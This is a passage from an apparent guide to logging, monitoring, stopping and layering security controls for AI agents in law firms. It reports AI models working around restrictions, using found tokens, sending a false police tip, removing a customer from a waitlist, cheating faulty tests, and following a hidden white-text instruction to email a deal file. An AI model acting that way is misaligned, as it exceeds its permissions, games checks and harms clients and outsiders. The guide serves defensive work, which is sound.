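The log entry should also record the versions of the model and system prompt, the agent's permissions at that moment, and the name of anyone who approved the message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that an agent may act differently on two identical prompts, so the request alone is not enough to reconstruct what happened. They advise operators to monitor an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and to log its tool use in a form that people can read.

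Some agents write out their reasoning. This can help an investigator, but it may not match what the agent did. The agencies suggest flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so a firm should not rely on the written reasoning alone.

### From an alert to revoked access

Monitoring software compares each entry with rules and with a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour. A rule describes something that should not happen, such as sending one bidder a reminder about another. If the agent usually opens six documents in a run and one day opens 90, the software raises an alert even though no rule limits the number.

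Rules miss errors that nobody foresaw. Baselines of the agent's past behaviour catch some of them, but an error that the agent has made since its first day will look normal. Baselines also produce false alarms when the work itself changes, as it does in the last week of a deal, and a new matter has no history to use for comparison.

A security analyst can look at the alert first, using only the matter number, the tool and the recipient. The analyst can see that the names don't match, but may not know that Bidder C and Bidder D have agreed to bid together, which would make the message harmless. Somebody on the matter has to judge whether it is. Only people on the matter should open the documents behind the alert, because ethical walls apply to reviewers too.

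The software can cut off access before anyone reviews the alert. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In this case, the firm could suspend the email tool and let the agent keep filing documents. Bidder D would still have the message, but the agent would send no more reminders.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in the company's own testing, that monitors for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When it finds any of these, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A law firm might do the same when an agent tries to open a file behind an ethical wall. But ending the task every time an agent works at an unusual hour would soon make the agent useless.

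### Logs the agent cannot change

Investigators must be able to trust the log. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. An opponent could hide the same request in a letter, and an agent that has to free up storage might delete old logs without being asked.

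The agent should therefore not have permission to write, edit or delete its own logs. Separate software between the agent and its tools should record each action, using an account the agent cannot use. The log storage should accept new entries but not allow changes to existing ones. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, a deleted entry leaves a visible break. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The administrators who run the agent should not also control the log storage. If they did, an intruder with one stolen password could misuse the agent and remove the evidence.

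Even an intact log can be misleading, because the actions of a confused deputy (an agent tricked into misusing its permissions) look normal in it. The input field is the most useful for detecting this, because it may show that the agent had just read an outsider's email. The firm should also compare the agent's log with those of the mail server and the document system, because tools can do things that the agent's monitoring does not capture. If the mail server sent a message that does not appear in the agent's log, the firm should find out why.

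### Two harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose the agents at a large firm take 10,000 actions in a day, two of which are harmful. The monitoring software flags 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 1.8 of the two harmful actions and raises about 100 false alarms. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of these roughly 102 alerts needs about eight and a half hours to check them all.

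When harm is rare, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Catching more of the harmful actions barely helps, since even perfect detection would produce only two real alerts among 102. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total to about 12 alerts.

Narrower permissions reduce the number of actions that need an alert. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 actions are searches and drafts inside a single matter, by agents that cannot open anything else or send anything out. The firm can log these and reserve alerts for the other 2,000. If both harmful actions are among the 2,000, the reviewer gets about 22 alerts, and one in 12 is real instead of one in 57.

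If the permissions also block one of the two harmful actions, the reviewer gets about 21 alerts, of which 0.9 on average are real. A smaller share of the alerts is real even though clients are safer, so a firm shouldn't judge its controls by that share.

Grouping alerts by matter helps the reviewer decide where to start. Suppose the original 10,000 actions are spread evenly over 500 matters, with 20 in each. If false alarms occur at random, only about eight matters will have two or more false alarms. A theft often takes several steps, such as opening a document and then sending it. If the two harmful actions are steps in one theft, the software has an 81% chance of flagging both. Starting with matters that have at least two alerts gives the reviewer about nine to examine first.

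In practice the gain would be smaller, because an unusual deal produces many false alarms. Grouping also pushes a single email that reveals a bid price to the bottom of the list. The firm needs a separate rule that sends such an email to a reviewer even if nothing else on the matter looks odd.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read and did. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or about one for every 2.3 million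 transcripts that Claude reviewed.

A firm could use the same two stages on a smaller scale, with simple rules first and a model second. But the reviewing model would read client documents, so it would need the same access limits as any other AI system. Hidden instructions copied into the log could mislead it too.

### How long detection took

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a different set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world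 impact minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

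The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and most accounts say the company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". They hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reported that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic contacted them.

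*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a review of transcripts uncovered most of the cases. Anthropic therefore probably had evidence of the false tip from the first night, but nobody was looking for it. The review began in July with security tests and reached less severe behaviour only later. A rule that flagged any form sent to an outside website could have raised an alert within seconds.

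Anthropic has since built software that blocked all the cases it described. The result is encouraging, but the test was weak because the company already knew those cases. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that the monitoring works. A law firm whose alerts fail should likewise suspend the agent's ability to contact outsiders until it has fixed the alerts. As Rijo notes, Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how common such actions are.

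Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. Persistence often leaves a pattern that a simple rule can find, in which a system refuses a request and the agent then obtains the same data by another route. The agencies also advise prioritising cases in which a guardrail or human reviewer blocked an action.

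One of the four security-test incidents took longer to find. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out a set from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A firm could make a similar mistake if one practice group's agent kept its logs somewhere the security staff didn't know about. Comparing the register of agents with the list of logs would reveal the gap.

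The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised a report by Australia's ABC News about an August 2026 case involving a gym booking system. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in the system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The directorate gave no detection time, but even immediate detection would have been too late to prevent the removal. The other customer had no access to the assistant's logs and might not have known why they had lost their place.

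A law firm's agent could harm an outsider in the same way, for example by cancelling another party's provisional date with a mediator. If the firm cannot reverse an action, it has to check it before the agent acts. If it can, it has to detect any error before somebody relies on the result. An agent's filing error on Monday may do no harm if the firm finds it on Tuesday, but it may do a lot if a deal closes on Wednesday before the firm has found it.

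### Logging and stop controls in current products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. For many business products, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

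Stop controls were more common. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one of a firm's ten agents misbehaves on the day of a closing, the firm will probably hesitate to use such a control because it would also stop the nine doing useful work.

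These figures are based on documentation, so they may miss controls that nobody wrote down. The researchers did not test the agents, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The researchers also left out specialised legal agents and companies' internal systems, and products have changed since. A firm can test a product before buying it by starting a long task with invented documents, pressing stop and counting the actions the agent takes afterwards.

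Staufer and colleagues also found that 21 of the agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. This affects detection because the recipient of a strange message is sometimes the first to notice a problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 left the name and contact fields of the police form blank, so the police had nobody to ask. A firm's agent should identify itself in every message to outsiders and name a person to contact.

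### How to stop an agent

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable because the instruction is only more text for the model to process. The firm should instead revoke the agent's credentials in each system the agent uses, starting with those that let it send data out. Some agents create others to handle parts of a task, so the firm also has to cancel any access the agent has already passed on. The mail server and document system must reject old login tokens immediately.

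Staff should next halt any actions the agent has queued. The bidders' agent may have scheduled three emails for the next morning, and the mail system would send them even after the agent lost its login. Staff should hold these emails and keep copies as evidence. They should also check whether another agent is about to act on the first one's output.

Before anyone repairs anything, the firm should preserve the logs, the prompts, the agent's stored notes and the outside documents as the model received them, because restoring the system can overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. The supplier may hold further records, so the firm should quickly ask it not to delete them. A contract under which the supplier keeps nothing protects the client's data in normal use, but leaves the supplier with little to investigate after an incident. If there is an open link to a client folder, staff should close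 it before preserving the other evidence, and write down its settings as they do so.

Staff can then restore old versions of files and withdraw permissions that the agent granted. They cannot undo the disclosure of a name to Bidder D, but the firm can ask Bidder D to delete the reminder and confirm who read it. If the agent stopped halfway through a task, somebody has to check which steps it completed, because two signed agreements may be in the right folder and two others missing.

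The partner in charge and the firm's general counsel should decide whether to tell the client, because the decision depends on what the information was worth and what the firm has promised. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 483 (2018) requires lawyers to tell current clients about a breach that involves, or is substantially likely to involve, material confidential information. The seller in this example would surely want to know that one bidder has learned the identity of another, since it could change what both of them offer. If the firm isn't yet sure what the agent sent, it can say so in a first notice and follow up later.

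The deadline for that notice often runs from when the firm discovers the breach. Under UK and EU data protection law, for example, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A firm with poor monitoring could therefore meet every deadline and still tell its client three months after the breach occurred. Concerned clients could ask in their guidelines how often the firm reviews its agents' logs.

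Anyone working on the matter should be able to stop an agent, but only a few people should be able to restart it. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 300 more actions while somebody spends ten minutes looking for an administrator. A firm can practise stopping a test agent and measure the time from the alert to the agent's last action. The team also needs a way to finish the work by hand, or partners will be reluctant to stop the agent on a busy day.

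### Logs as evidence and as a liability

Logs are the best proof that a firm supervised its AI. A regulator can use them to see who approved a message and how long the approver looked at it. A firm without these records may be unable to answer a court's questions, as in a recent American case where nobody had kept all of an expert team's prompts.

However, the same logs gather privileged material from every matter in one place. An entry may contain a lawyer's question about a weak witness, the passages the agent retrieved and a draft settlement offer. A thief would want the logs more than most individual files. The chats that CodeWall could reach at McKinsey were in plain text. Opponents may also demand the logs in litigation. Privilege still protects much of their contents, but the firm would have to review the entries and justify each claim of privilege. A log that software creates in the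 ordinary course of business is less likely to count as work product than notes a lawyer makes for a lawsuit. Logging what staff type into chat tools raises similar problems.

A firm can reduce the conflict by splitting each entry:

| Part of the record | Where to keep it | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, agent, matter number, document numbers, tool, recipient, approver | Central log | Security and risk staff | As long as the matter file |
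| Full prompts, retrieved passages and answers | A store for each matter, with its own encryption key | People on the matter | Perhaps six months |
| Everything connected with an incident | Separate evidence store | Investigators | Until the incident and any claims are over |

The central log refers to documents by number and holds a fingerprint of each one, so the firm can prove which version the agent read without copying the text into the log. Security staff can still see when one agent searches across many matters. The log must use matter numbers and restrict access, because even a list of recipients may reveal who is buying whom. If an intruder steals the store for one matter, the others remain encrypted under different keys.

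The six-month retention period is a judgement, and the best guide to it is how long incidents take to detect. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the Philadelphia transcript long before 28 September. A six-month limit would have preserved that transcript, but perhaps not the record of the January incident, which Anthropic found in August. A firm that reviews its logs every week can delete the full text sooner than one that looks only after a complaint.

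The firm should set log retention periods in advance and follow them, because deleting logs after a dispute has begun looks like destroying evidence, which courts can punish. Once the firm expects a lawsuit, it has to suspend deletion for the matters involved. Separate log stores let it do this without also keeping every other client's prompts. If a client's terms require the firm to delete its files at the end of a matter, the firm should agree with the client at the outset whether those files include the logs.

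## Why firms separate the layers and how the layers fail together

When a bid price reaches the wrong bidder, the cause may be the mail server, the associate who approved the message, or the AI agent's permissions. Dividing controls into three layers gives each kind of fault its own remedy and usually its own owner. This is useful only if the layers need different treatment, and how well it protects clients depends on the layers not failing at the same time.

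### Which layer stops which threat

The main argument for separate layers is that they stop different threats. The ratings in the table are judgements. "Prevents" means a working control can stop the harm, "limits" means it reduces the harm, and "detects" means it alerts somebody.

| Threat | Technical layer | Workforce layer | AI-specific layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Prevents (login checks, patching) | Prevents some attacks (staff refuse a fraudulent call) | Limits (a stolen account reaches one matter through the assistant) |
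| Careless employee | Detects (scanners flag client text) | Prevents (training, approved tools) | Limits (the assistant cannot show the file to another client's team) |
| Malicious employee | Limits (access rights) | Prevents some fraud (a second person approves payments) | Detects (alerts on suspicious prompts) |
| Injected agent | Limits (blocked outbound traffic) | Detects (an approver notices the wrong recipient) | Prevents (the agent has no tool that can send the file) |
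| Agent exceeding its task | Limits (backups restore deleted files) | Detects (a professional checks the work) | Prevents (the agent has no permission to delete or sign) |
| Supplier failure | Limits (network separation keeps the intruder out of the firm) | Limits (staff keep restricted files out of the tool) | Limits (the system sends only the passages it needs) |

An injected agent follows an outsider who, in the survey by Kim and colleagues, cannot touch the agent but can plant text where it will read it. An agent that exceeds its task has no outsider behind it. Three American agencies make the same distinction in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which they wrote mainly for companies that train and test advanced AI. They call an agent's action "uninstructed" only if neither its operator nor an attacker directed it. (NIST is the National Institute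 of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency.)

Only the AI-specific layer prevents harm in the two rows about agents. A firm with strong passwords and well-trained staff, but no limits on its agents, could only detect or reduce the harm. No layer prevents a supplier's failure, because the firm does not run the supplier's systems.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing controls so that each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. By that standard, a firm that already runs a phishing course gains less from a second one than from a limit on what its AI agents can send.

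Chu (2026) makes a stronger claim in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, stating as a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu's seven layers are parts of an agent system, such as its memory and tools, so the theorem does not apply directly to passwords and staff rules. Attacks on firms also tend to cross layers. Bain's exposed password, for example, was a technical flaw, but presumably a person put it in the code.

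The table also has a weakness as an argument for separating the layers, because most entries in its last column describe permissions and alerts, which IT departments managed long before they had AI agents.

### Expertise, evidence and speed

Few people are good at all three of these jobs: writing a parameterised query, drafting a rule that a tired associate will follow, and testing whether a model obeys hidden text. A firm therefore needs several specialists, though not necessarily in separate departments.

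The layers also leave different evidence. A firm can show a client a penetration test report for the technical layer, training records for its staff and a log of actions for its AI agents. In *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, Mushahwar and Wagner (2026) argue that most organisations have AI policies but little proof that anything enforces them. At a legal technology fair, one of the two lawyers asked a vendor's representative how a product enforced the data policies it advertised. The representative showed a PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins. Mushahwar and Wagner want a log that ties every agent action to a credential and a named human supervisor.

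This is a good reason to ask separate questions about each layer, since a training certificate doesn't show what an agent can send. It is a weaker reason to buy separate systems, and Mushahwar and Wagner themselves advise firms to check first what their existing security and identity software can record. Even then, a log can prove what happened without proving that a control held, as Sure (2026) points out in *CAGE-1*, a proposed and experimentally untested method for evaluating agents.

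The layers differ more clearly in how fast they change. Programmers have used the same defence against SQL injection for decades, whereas researchers are still agreeing on terms for attacks on agents. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems with a new index for agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, and the firm's tests of the old one may no longer apply.

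But conventional security changes fast too, and firms sometimes have to patch a server within a day. The difference in speed is mainly a reason to review the layers on separate dates. A firm might retest its agents after every model update, patch its servers as flaws appear and revise its staff policy once or twice a year.

### How existing standards divide controls

Older schemes managed without an AI layer:

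| Scheme | How it divides controls | Where limits on an AI agent fit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Technical and organisational measures | Both |
| ISO 27001 (2022 version) | Organisational, people, physical and technological controls | Mostly technological, with supplier terms under organisational |
| ISO 42001 (2023) | Nine areas, including impact on people, data, life cycle, use and suppliers | Mainly life cycle and use |
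| NIST's planned overlays | Existing security controls, adapted to each type of AI | Volumes on single agents and groups of agents |

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that the UK also kept, requires security measures appropriate to the risk. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing. It also requires the firm to ensure that people working for it handle personal data only on its instructions. An agent's permissions are a technical measure and the decision about who sets them is an organisational one, but a regulator will care more about whether these measures were adequate than about how the firm classified them.

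ISO 27001 lists 93 controls in its annex: 37 organisational, 8 for people, 14 physical and 34 technological. The three layers in a professional firm correspond roughly to this list, with AI controls separated into their own layer and physical controls included in the technical layer. Locks still matter because a thief who takes an unlocked laptop with an AI assistant open can use the assistant without prompt injection.

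ISO 42001 adds requirements that would have little place in a security standard. An organisation must assess how its AI system may affect people outside the organisation, record where the system's data came from and state what the system is for. An audit firm's assessment might show that a tool for flagging suspicious expenses flags part-time staff more often, even though no data has leaked. ISO 42001 uses the same management structure as ISO 27001, so a firm can run both with one set of audits and reviews.

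NIST's current work is closer to a single scheme. SP 800-53 is its large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts part of the catalogue to a particular use. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), the concept paper for the AI overlays called the risks "distinct from traditional software" but proposed addressing them with "familiar" controls. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists planned overlays for assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The project's name changed in October, after an executive order directed American agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

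NIST's January outline (2026) shows how an overlay works. The overlay assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and NIST's ordinary controls for moderate-risk systems, and it explains what each relevant control means for AI. Least privilege, for example, applies to models and data pipelines as well as users. For all eleven sample controls in the outline's summary table, NIST leaves the requirement unchanged and adds an explanation. For vulnerability scanning, it also adjusts a setting.

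That is quite strong evidence that much of AI security consists of existing controls with new instructions. But the evidence comes from predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and agents may need more controls. NIST asked reviewers whether the overlay needs controls that NIST's catalogue lacks, and it plans to finish the series in 2027.

### The case against a separate discipline

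The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies want organisations to handle AI security inside their existing frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". Those frameworks already include tested methods for managing identities, monitoring systems and responding to incidents. AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they face the same threats as other systems, and an agent can make an ordinary weakness much more harmful. As organisations build AI into more of their work, the agencies expect AI risks to become indistinguishable from other risks.

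The failures at professional firms mostly support the agencies' view. CodeWall's attacks on three consultancies relied on ordinary flaws, and IBM's testers found ordinary flaws in two agent systems. A separate AI team might have focused on the model and missed all of them. Attacks can also cross the boundaries between teams. An attacker may use a web flaw to change a prompt, then use the prompt to reach client files, and a security team that watches the whole route is more likely to detect this.

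The security team already has people on call at night, a tested incident plan and the authority to disconnect a system, all of which a new AI team would need years to build.

This argument is convincing about who should run AI security, but firms still need AI-specific controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners reject a separate discipline for AI security, yet they ask organisations to strengthen both conventional controls and "AI-specific security practices". They also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for AI agents, and advise against relying on any single mechanism.

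A security team can also miss some incidents. When the bidders' agent accepts an amended confidentiality agreement, nobody has broken in and no data has leaked, so a security analyst could reasonably close an alert that would worry a lawyer. Somebody who knows the client's work has to help decide what counts as an incident.

### What separation costs

Separate owners leave gaps between them, such as the delay before a new ethical wall reaches the assistant's index. The conflicts team updates its own system, the IT department updates the document store, and the AI team assumes that the index will follow, so nobody checks the index even though each team has done its job. Sure lists eight groups, including business owners, model suppliers, and security and risk teams, among whom responsibility for an agent's action can become unclear.

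Separation also duplicates work. A firm may have to state who can log in to the same assistant on a client's security questionnaire, the client's AI questionnaire and an insurer's renewal form, and three departments may answer differently. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from the group behind the standard list of web flaws, matches 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. The need for such a map suggests that the frameworks overlap considerably, and a firm can use it to give the same answer on each form.

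The least visible drawback of extra layers is false comfort. After the attacks of September 2001, experts told the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the plants less safe. He gave three reasons: one cause may defeat all the guards, each guard may rely on the others to stay alert, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the first.

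A simulation of guards is weak evidence about law firms, but lawyers could plausibly behave the same way. An associate who knows that a filter scans every outgoing email may read the agent's draft less carefully. A partner who has heard that there are three layers of controls may let an agent work on a matter it should have been kept out of.

Controls can stay distinct under one governance structure. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes a similar arrangement for large organisations, in which separate risk registers (lists of risks and planned responses) feed one overall profile that senior leaders oversee. In a law firm, one committee could keep a single register that lists an owner for every control in every layer.

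This would remove most of the duplicated work. It would close the gap around the ethical wall only if the register also named one person to own the handover and confirm that the wall has reached the document store, the index and the assistant's saved notes. It could increase false comfort if the committee combined everything into one green or red score, because strong passwords might hide an agent with no limits. The reply also does nothing about events that disable several controls at once, and a single structure can create new ones. For instance, a committee that wrongly classifies a matter as low risk will weaken all three layers for that client.

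The reply is right under those conditions. A firm should keep the controls distinct because they stop different threats, but it should put one body in charge of them because the threats cross from one layer to another.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose an attack has to get past all three layers. The technical layer fails 10% of the time, the workforce layer 20% and the AI-specific layer 10%. These rates are invented, since firms do not publish real ones. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail is:

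0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Now add an event that disables every layer at once and occurs in 1% of attacks. The three layers still fail separately in 0.2% of the remaining 99%:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.012, or about 1.2%

The rare shared event makes a successful attack six times as likely and changes where the firm should spend its money. Halving the failure rate of every layer would reduce the chance of a successful attack only from 1.2% to about 1.02%, whereas halving the chance of the shared event would reduce that figure to about 0.7%.

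Engineers have studied such common-cause failures for decades in systems with backup parts. Littlewood and Strigini apply this work to security and conclude that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, programs written by separate teams for the same job still tended to fail together, but using several was much more reliable on average than using one. Overlapping controls are therefore worth having, even though multiplying their failure rates exaggerates the benefit.

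Controls can fail together even when no single event disables them, because some attacks are hard for all of them. For two controls A and B, Littlewood and Strigini give this formula:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average rates at which the two controls miss attacks. θ_A and θ_B are their chances of missing one particular attack, and the covariance, cov, is positive when the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B. Take a filter that looks for hidden instructions and a person who approves the agent's messages, again with invented rates:

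| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Filter misses | Approver misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Subtle | 10% | 82% | 65% | 53.3% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5.6% |

Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates suggests that 2% of attacks will get past both, but the true figure is 5.6% because subtle attacks tend to evade both layers. The covariance between the miss rates accounts for the other 3.6 percentage points. An attacker who learns this and sends only subtle attacks will succeed more than half the time. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want security products tested separately on each type of attack. A firm can test its own controls this way, and has reason to distrust any supplier that offers only a single detection rate.

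### Shared causes inside a firm

Whether two controls are separate depends on the threat. If a firm keeps copies of a server in two cities, a fire can destroy one copy without affecting the other, but a flaw in the software they share exposes both. The table applies this to professional firms.

| Shared cause | What can fail together | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | Mail rules, agent permissions and logs | Different accounts for each, and a second person to approve changes |
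| One supplier | Email, document labels and the assistant | Enforce the most important ethical walls in another company's product |
| One database | Users' chats and the assistant's instructions, as in McKinsey's Lilli | Store the instructions elsewhere, where the application cannot change them |
| One model checking another | The work and the check | Add a fixed software rule or a person |
| One deadline | Careful approval, permissions and checking | Allow no new agent permissions in the last days of a deal |

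A single supplier is probably the hardest shared point of failure to avoid. Many firms buy their email, document storage and AI assistant from Microsoft because the products work well together. A second supplier adds cost, contracts and another place where data can leak, so separating everything would be a mistake. A firm could start with the few matters where one leak would do the most damage, and check that no single account or product can give the wrong people access to them.

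A deadline can weaken all three layers at once. It is the easiest shared cause of failure to overlook, because it does not appear in any diagram of the firm's systems. For example, on the night before a closing, when the file is most valuable, an administrator grants an agent wider access to save time, the associate approves its messages in batches, and the partner reads only the first page.

### When AI systems check one another

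The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the other does too, both are wrong 5% of the time, and the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors.

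Buying the checker from another developer may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims and read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Under one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under a second method it rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

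Better models may share more of the mistakes that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as capability rose. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions. These papers all studied judging claims and answers, so the overlap could be larger or smaller when the task is spotting a hidden instruction in a contract.

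Agents can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited cheating and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

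When the record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, but 94% did when it showed a teammate's cheating marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that used the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw one cheated too. This shows that agents with a shared record do not fail independently, so a firm cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that they all fail. Vaid did not test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after reading accepted cheats.

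A law firm could create the same conditions without noticing. Suppose twenty agents review contracts, and the software marks a contract as complete once every field has an entry. One agent enters "no issues" without reading the document. If the other agents can see that the software accepted the entry, some may do the same, and a checking agent that relies on the record may not object.

The experiments also suggest remedies. When agents could see one cheater and nothing was marked as accepted, 61 of 80 cheated. A warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning, so a firm should check work before its software approves it. Giving the next task to a new agent that had only the previous agent's notes removed most of the effect.

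These results come from programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### One attack through every layer

Suppose a law firm acts for the buyer of a manufacturing company and uses an AI agent to review 300 contracts that the seller has uploaded. One contract contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reviewer to email the whole deal file to the seller's lawyer. The lawyer's address is already on the matter's record because the two firms write to each other every day. The agent can open the buyer's own papers, including a memo with the highest price the buyer would pay, and it follows the hidden instruction.

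Each layer still has one control that could stop the email. In the AI-specific layer, the agent's email tool holds every message until a person approves it. In the workforce layer, an associate must check the recipient and attachments before approving. In the technical layer, the mail server blocks files labelled "restricted" from leaving the firm.

| What fails | What happens | Does the seller learn the price? |
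|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The associate sees the memo attached and refuses | No |
| Technical layer | The associate refuses, and nobody notices that the mail rule is off | No |
| Workforce layer | The associate approves without reading, and the mail server blocks the message | No |
| AI-specific layer | The tool sends without asking, and the mail server blocks the message | No |
| Workforce and AI-specific layers | The tool sends without asking, and the mail server blocks the message | No |
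| Technical and workforce layers | The associate approves, and the message leaves | Yes |
| Technical and AI-specific layers | The tool sends without asking, and the message leaves | Yes |
| All three | The message leaves | Yes |

Any one layer can fail without harm to the client, but the seller learns the price if the mail server fails along with either the email tool or the associate. The approval step works only if the tool holds the message and the associate reads it, so these two controls form a single barrier. If the tool fails, for example, it never requests approval, and even a careful associate cannot stop the message.

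The approval step now works only if both of its parts work. With the same failure rates as before, that happens 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the time, so the step fails 28% of the time. The mail server fails 10% of the time, so the price leaks in 0.28 × 0.10 = 2.8% of such attacks. That is 14 times the 0.2% that a firm would get by multiplying the three failure rates.

One working layer can also hide a failure in another. If the mail rule that blocks restricted files is off, the associate's refusal to send one still prevents the leak, and everybody concludes that the system works. The firm discovers the fault only when the associate is away and a file leaks. It should therefore test each control on its own, for example by sending a dummy restricted file straight to the mail server.

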